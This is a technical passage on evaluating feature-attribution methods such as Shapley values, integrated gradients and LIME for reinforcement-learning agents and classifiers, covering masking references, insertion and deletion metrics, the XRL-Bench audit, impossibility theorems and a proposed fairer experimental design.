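The difference is c × (d + 1 − p − q)/d. Giving half of c to each feature and treating the halves as separate effects produces the same total, and an equal split is exactly how Shapley values handle an interaction. So if features interact only in pairs, and φ_i is the Shapley value of the feature at position i,

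insertion area − deletion area = Σ φ_i × (d + 1 − 2i)/d

The weights fall steadily from the first position to the last, so no ranking can have a higher combined score than the Shapley order. For the braking agent, the formula gives (2 − 1) × 2/3 = 0.67, which matches the earlier calculation.

The rule can fail when larger groups of features interact. Suppose three features add 3 to the output only when all three are present, and a fourth adds 0.9 by itself. The Shapley values are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, so the fourth feature ranks last and the combined score is 0.075. Moving it to second place raises the score to 0.225.

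A Shapley ranking has an advantage when features are redundant, because it accounts for what happens when several are missing. But with pairwise interactions, the combined score is a weighted sum of Shapley values. A high score then confirms that the method estimated those values well for that mask and output, but it is not independent evidence that the mask represents missing information sensibly.

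A method that needs far fewer runs of the policy can have the same advantage. If features interact only in pairs, a feature's Shapley value is the average of the gain from restoring it alone to the fully masked input and the loss from masking it alone in the real one. For the braking agent, the gains are (4, 4, 1) and the losses are (0, 0, 1), which average to (2, 2, 1). For 20 features, this method takes 42 runs, compared with more than a million for exact Shapley values.

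### When the explanation and the test share a reference

The formula assumes that the Shapley values and the test use the same mask. If the masks differ, even exact Shapley values can do worse than chance. For example, with the reference (1, 0, 0), the braking agent's Shapley values rank speed first, and this ranking does worse than a random one on a deletion test that masks with zeros.

Hama and colleagues measured the effect of changing the reference on a network that predicts the combined mass of two particles after a collision. They scored rankings of its 16 input features for 2,000 collisions by the area between each curve and a straight line joining its ends, so higher is better for both insertion and deletion. One reference was a similar real collision. The other was the average of all the collisions. The table gives the insertion score and then the deletion score:

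| Method | Similar collision as reference | Average collision as reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP | 18.5 / 16.8 | 23.5 / 7.6 |
| IG | 18.3 / 16.3 | 21.5 / 6.9 |
| LIME | 17.3 / 15.8 | 11.9 / 1.4 |
| Gradient × input | 7.6 / 7.9 | 21.6 / 6.0 |

KernelSHAP came first in all four columns, but the order of the other methods changed. Gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, scored less than half as much as IG with the first reference and about the same as IG on insertion with the second. This is probably because multiplying by the value in effect measures the change from zero. The researchers had rescaled every feature to have an average of zero, so the average collision was almost exactly the zero reference that gradient × input implicitly uses. They remark that methods using the test's reference values can be expected to score higher.

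In a second experiment, on house prices in Bangalore, KernelSHAP scored 0.628 on insertion and IG scored 0.572, while KernelSHAP, IG and DeepLIFT were nearly tied on deletion. Plain gradients scored below a random ranking on both metrics. So Shapley values can beat plain gradients by a clear margin and IG by a small one, even when Shapley values and IG both use the right reference.

In reinforcement learning, the strongest evidence for the effect of masks is the experiment by Huber and colleagues, in which changing a method's mask reversed its results. They did not test Shapley methods, but the Shapley axioms do not prevent the same problem.

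When an explanation method and a score use the same mask, they also share the off-distribution inputs it creates. In one pair of collisions, mixing features from both made the network's output jump so far that the insertion score exceeded 150 GeV, although every real collision in the data had a mass between 2 and 110 GeV. KernelSHAP and IG both correctly identified the features that caused the jump, so they faithfully explained the network's behaviour, but on an input that may be physically impossible.

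Studies of image classifiers have tried to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of showing the model an unfamiliar, masked image. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this off-distribution problem one of the most fatal flaws of pixel flipping. To check for it, the paper uses an attribution method to select a fixed set of pixels, then masks pixels from that set in random order. This helps show how much of the fall in the classifier's score comes from isolated black dots and how much from losing important pixels.

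Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the masked area can also confound results, because it can reveal information even after the pixel values are gone. If a tester blacks out a dog exactly along its outline, the silhouette still shows a dog. They also note that different masking tests give conflicting rankings of methods. Their test, ROAD, reduces this leakage and makes the rankings more consistent without retraining the classifier.

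### Auditing XRL-Bench

Xiong and colleagues made several other choices that could have helped Shapley-style methods or held back their rivals. The table separates what they documented from what is only an inference:

| Choice | Documented | Inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared mask | AIM and AUM mask with zeros | DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and IG also used zeros as their reference |
| Two rankings | Methods with signed scores kept the better of two rankings; SARFA and blur-based saliency had one | This raised the signed methods' scores noticeably |
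| Chosen actions | TabularSHAP learns from the agent's actions, and AIM and AUM record actions | This match explains much of TabularSHAP's lead |
| All actions | Blur-based saliency adds up changes in all actions, while the tests record one | The mismatch lowered its scores |
| Blur on a table | The benchmark applied a blur-based method to lists of numbers | Mixing unrelated columns caused its near-chance results |
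| Default settings | Every method ran with its original defaults | SARFA and blur-based saliency would have improved with tuning |

The second ranking can matter a lot. For the earlier policy that outputs 3x1 − 2x2 + x3, the signed order is better for deletion, but the absolute order is better for the noise metric PGI. When noise is added to the top two features, the output varies by about 3.6 times the size of the noise under the absolute order, compared with 3.2 times under the signed order. Signed scores can be ranked in whichever order suits each metric, but blur-based saliency gives only the absolute order.

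TabularSHAP's lead over LIME, DeepSHAP and IG may come from the match between the surrogate's training data and the recorded action. Having two rankings can't explain the lead, because the other three methods had two as well. A shared zero reference can't explain it either, since TreeSHAP uses no reference input.

But TabularSHAP differs from DeepSHAP in several ways. It explains trees instead of the network and actions instead of Q-values, and it uses a different kind of masking. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so the benchmark cannot show how much of the lead comes from Shapley values. A simpler method applied to the same trees might have produced an equally good ranking.

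### Training an explanation to score well

If a high area were enough to establish fidelity, the best explanation would be whatever ranking has the highest area. Møller and colleagues took this idea literally and built Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to rank the pixels of an image for a fixed classifier:

1. The second network gives every pixel a score.
2. The program picks a random number k, adds random noise to the scores and keeps the top k pixels.
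3. It replaces the remaining pixels with black, a blurred copy or random noise, chosen at random.
4. It adjusts the second network to make the classifier's original answer more probable.

Because k varies, training improves the whole insertion curve instead of one point on it. The noise makes the yes-or-no choice of pixels trainable by gradients.

A test of Ra-NEM on 1,000 photographs and four classifiers scored each explanation by the area under its insertion curve, starting from a blurred image, minus the area under its deletion curve, ending at a black one. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, RISE 0.422, IG 0.374, GradientSHAP 0.343 and plain gradients 0.294, so GradientSHAP had no advantage over RISE or IG despite being based on Shapley values.

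Ra-NEM's success is partly circular, because it trained on the masks that the test uses. On one classifier, ConvNeXt, its lead over RISE was 0.199 when the test masked with black and 0.063 when it used blur. The three methods in that check ranked in the same order under black, blur and noise, which suggests that the lead does not depend on any one mask, although Ra-NEM had trained on all three. On another classifier, VGG16, Ra-NEM came fifth, and RISE beat it by 0.139. Møller and colleagues suspect that it sometimes marks the wrong area because, once trained, it predicts a ranking without checking it against the classifier's output.

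With the black mask on ConvNeXt, IG scored 0.191 and Ra-NEM scored 0.466. If pixels interacted only in pairs, and both areas used that mask, the exact Shapley order would score at least as high as Ra-NEM. Either IG is a poor substitute for Shapley values on this classifier, or pixels interact in groups larger than two. Both are plausible for photographs.

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, go further and prove that a single explanation can be optimal on ten faithfulness metrics at once. But they assume that an attribution exists whose sums rank every set of features correctly by importance. The braking agent has no such attribution. Masking speed alone has more effect than masking either sensor alone, so speed would need a higher score than each sensor. Speed and one sensor would then have a higher total than the two sensors, even though masking both sensors lowers the output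 by 4 and masking speed and one sensor lowers it by only 1.

### Criteria that reverse the order

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are more than measurement error. They describe a faithfulness test in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the output on each one, and how to combine the judgements. The general idea of faithfulness does not determine any of these choices.

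One of the criteria they analyse is infidelity, which measures how well the attributions predict the effect of a change. If masking a set of features sets them from 1 to 0, it is

infidelity = the average over masked sets of (sum of their attributions − fall in the output)²

Lower is better. The braking example shows how infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can favour different explanations. The table compares the Shapley values with one-at-a-time masking, using only the top feature for comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

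| Criterion | Shapley (2, 2, 1) | One at a time (0, 0, 1) | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness (high is good) | 0 | 1 | One at a time |
| Sufficiency (low is good) | 1 | 4 | Shapley |
| Infidelity, one feature masked | 2.67 | 0 | One at a time |
| Infidelity, any set masked | 2 | 4 | Shapley |

The Shapley values score better than the other methods when the test includes inputs with several features missing, and worse when it changes only one feature at a time. Even when infidelity is the only metric, the ranking can reverse depending on which sets of features the tester masks. The right criterion therefore depends on whether the question is about one failed sensor or the obstacle itself.

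Shanklin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. They examine a bank's proposed procedure, which ranks lists of reasons by their average Shapley contribution. The legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but not others. They also cite a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues, which borrowed reliability tests from psychometrics and found that saliency metrics do not all measure the same kind of fidelity. Averaging such metrics into one score would therefore hide their disagreement.

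### Limits proved for SHAP and IG

Even a perfect estimate of SHAP or IG can give little information about the effect of a small change to the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, proves this for any method that has both completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

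Two policies with a single input, x, illustrate the proof. Let the reference value of x be 0 and the current value be 1. Policy A outputs x. Policy B's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls in a straight line through 1 at x = 1. Both policies output 0 at the reference and 1 in the current state, so any complete method gives x an attribution of 1 in both cases. The attribution therefore doesn't distinguish the policies, even though a small increase in x from its current value would raise A's output and lower B's.

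The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. For almost any attribution and any behaviour near the current input, a moderately flexible network can have both. In the language of hypothesis tests,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the guaranteed rate of correct answers is no better than for random guessing. For small enough changes, the plain gradient answers the same question perfectly.

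The theorem concerns the worst case, and a trained network might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several datasets and tested whether the methods could tell whether to raise or lower a feature to increase the output, and whether the output is sensitive to a feature. SHAP and IG performed close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

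Shapley values' success in deletion tests is consistent with the theorem, because masking moves a feature all the way to its reference value, whereas the theorem is about changes near the current value. AIM and PGI differ in much the same way, but GradientSHAP and IG did well on PGI in CartPole, so the theorem shows only that these methods can fail on small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model on the relevant changes, which can be simpler and more reliable than any attribution.

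Later researchers have drawn different lessons from the result. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, attribute it to very general assumptions about the model and criticise the axioms themselves. They prove that completeness, linearity and a rule that unused features get 0 together force a method's attributions close to

gradient × (current value − reference value)

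when the model is nearly linear and the method responds smoothly to changes in the model. SHAP and IG would then have little room to differ, so a near-tie between them on a simple policy is unsurprising. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity and build attributions from simple yes-or-no functions. One version scores a feature by the average output when that feature stays fixed and the others vary over their full range. It avoids the need for a single reference, but varying features independently can still produce impossible states.

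Another response is to give credit to a group of correlated features as a whole. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. For the braking agent, giving 4 to the pair of sensors and 1 to speed predicts the output exactly whenever the tester masks the sensors together. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* still scores features individually but changes the payoff that the Shapley formula divides, and argues that this can remove misleading scores.

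*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, whatever payoff is used. The computer-checked proof relies on the existence of equally good models that use the features differently. For example, two braking networks could perform equally well while one relies on the left sensor and the other on the right. Faithful rankings for the two networks would have to differ, so a test that rewards stability across retrained agents would penalise them.

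### Comparisons that do not depend on masking

One way to avoid a shared mask is to compare attributions with a known answer. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, did this with three artificial classification tasks, each with 20 features of which only five or six mattered. The true importance came from the formula that generated the data. The table shows the average rank correlation between each method's attributions and that answer:

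| Method | Linear task | Nonlinear task | Task with interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| IG | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |

DeepSHAP beat IG on all three tasks without a masking test. This is some of the better evidence for a real advantage, but DeepSHAP averaged over 200 reference inputs while IG used one, so the averaging could explain its lead. The formula also describes the data rather than the network, so if the network had learned to use an irrelevant feature, a faithful explanation would look wrong. Katakam reduced this risk by excluding wrong predictions.

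The lead disappeared on two real datasets, where the test replaced the highest-ranked features with their averages, retrained the network and measured its accuracy. The five methods' areas differed by less than 0.01, with IG first on one dataset and LIME on the other. Hama and colleagues found similar results with KernelSHAP and IG. Retraining lets a network switch to a redundant feature, so the test measures whether the data can replace the lost information, not whether the original network relied on it.

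*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that sampled Shapley values beat IG and gradient × input on three classifiers in a test that masks patches of photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation also beat IG and gradient × input. Compared with Shapley sampling, it scored higher on one classifier, about the same on another and slightly lower on the third. It does not compute Shapley values, so a method does not have to satisfy the Shapley axioms to score well.

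A comparison on databases suggests that a much simpler method than Shapley estimation is often enough. Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, tested two Shapley estimates, a learned mask and a method that replaces one column at a time. The one-column method often gave nearly the same rankings as the Shapley estimates with much less computation. The methods agreed more when the network predicted a number than when it chose a category. The explanations covered whole datasets, so averaging may have hidden differences in individual predictions. Still, the area formula predicts this result if most interactions between columns are weak.

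### How to separate merit from artefact

A better comparison would start with precautions like those in *MambaLIFT* (2026), a study of attributions for image classifiers. Its researchers chose their settings on separate images, named the main mask before the final test and used it for every method. They then repeated the test with a blurred mask, leaving the attributions unchanged. For agents, a fuller design could work as follows:

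1. Use several trained agents and some artificial ones with known formulas, both with and without redundant features.
2. Make every method explain the same output, such as the chosen action's Q-value minus the average across actions, and fix the ranking rule for each metric in advance.
3. Compute each explanation with two different references, and test each one with both masks.
4. Include a random ranking, one-at-a-time masking, the cheap average of masking and restoring each feature alone, and the best possible ranking.
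5. For TabularSHAP, train one set of trees on actions and another on Q-values, then apply both TreeSHAP and one-at-a-time masking to each.

If the Shapley methods lead only when their reference matches the test's mask, the lead is an artefact. If they also lead with mismatched masks, and mainly on agents with redundant features, that is good evidence of their merit. If they only tie with a simple average of each feature's effect on a full input and on an empty one, the benefit comes from testing both inputs, and the other feature orders are unnecessary. And if one-at-a-time masking does as well as TreeSHAP on the same trees, TabularSHAP's scores are due to the surrogate.

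Unfamiliar inputs could still distort all of these results, so some of the agents should learn to play with missing features, as in the Connect Four study. Explanations of those agents may not apply to agents trained on complete states, which may use their inputs differently.

CartPole would be a practical place to start. It has four features, so there are only 16 masked inputs per state for each reference, and their outputs are enough to calculate the exact Shapley values, the simple controls and the areas of all 24 possible rankings. Covering every CartPole state in XRL-Bench with two references would take about 4 million runs of a very small network.
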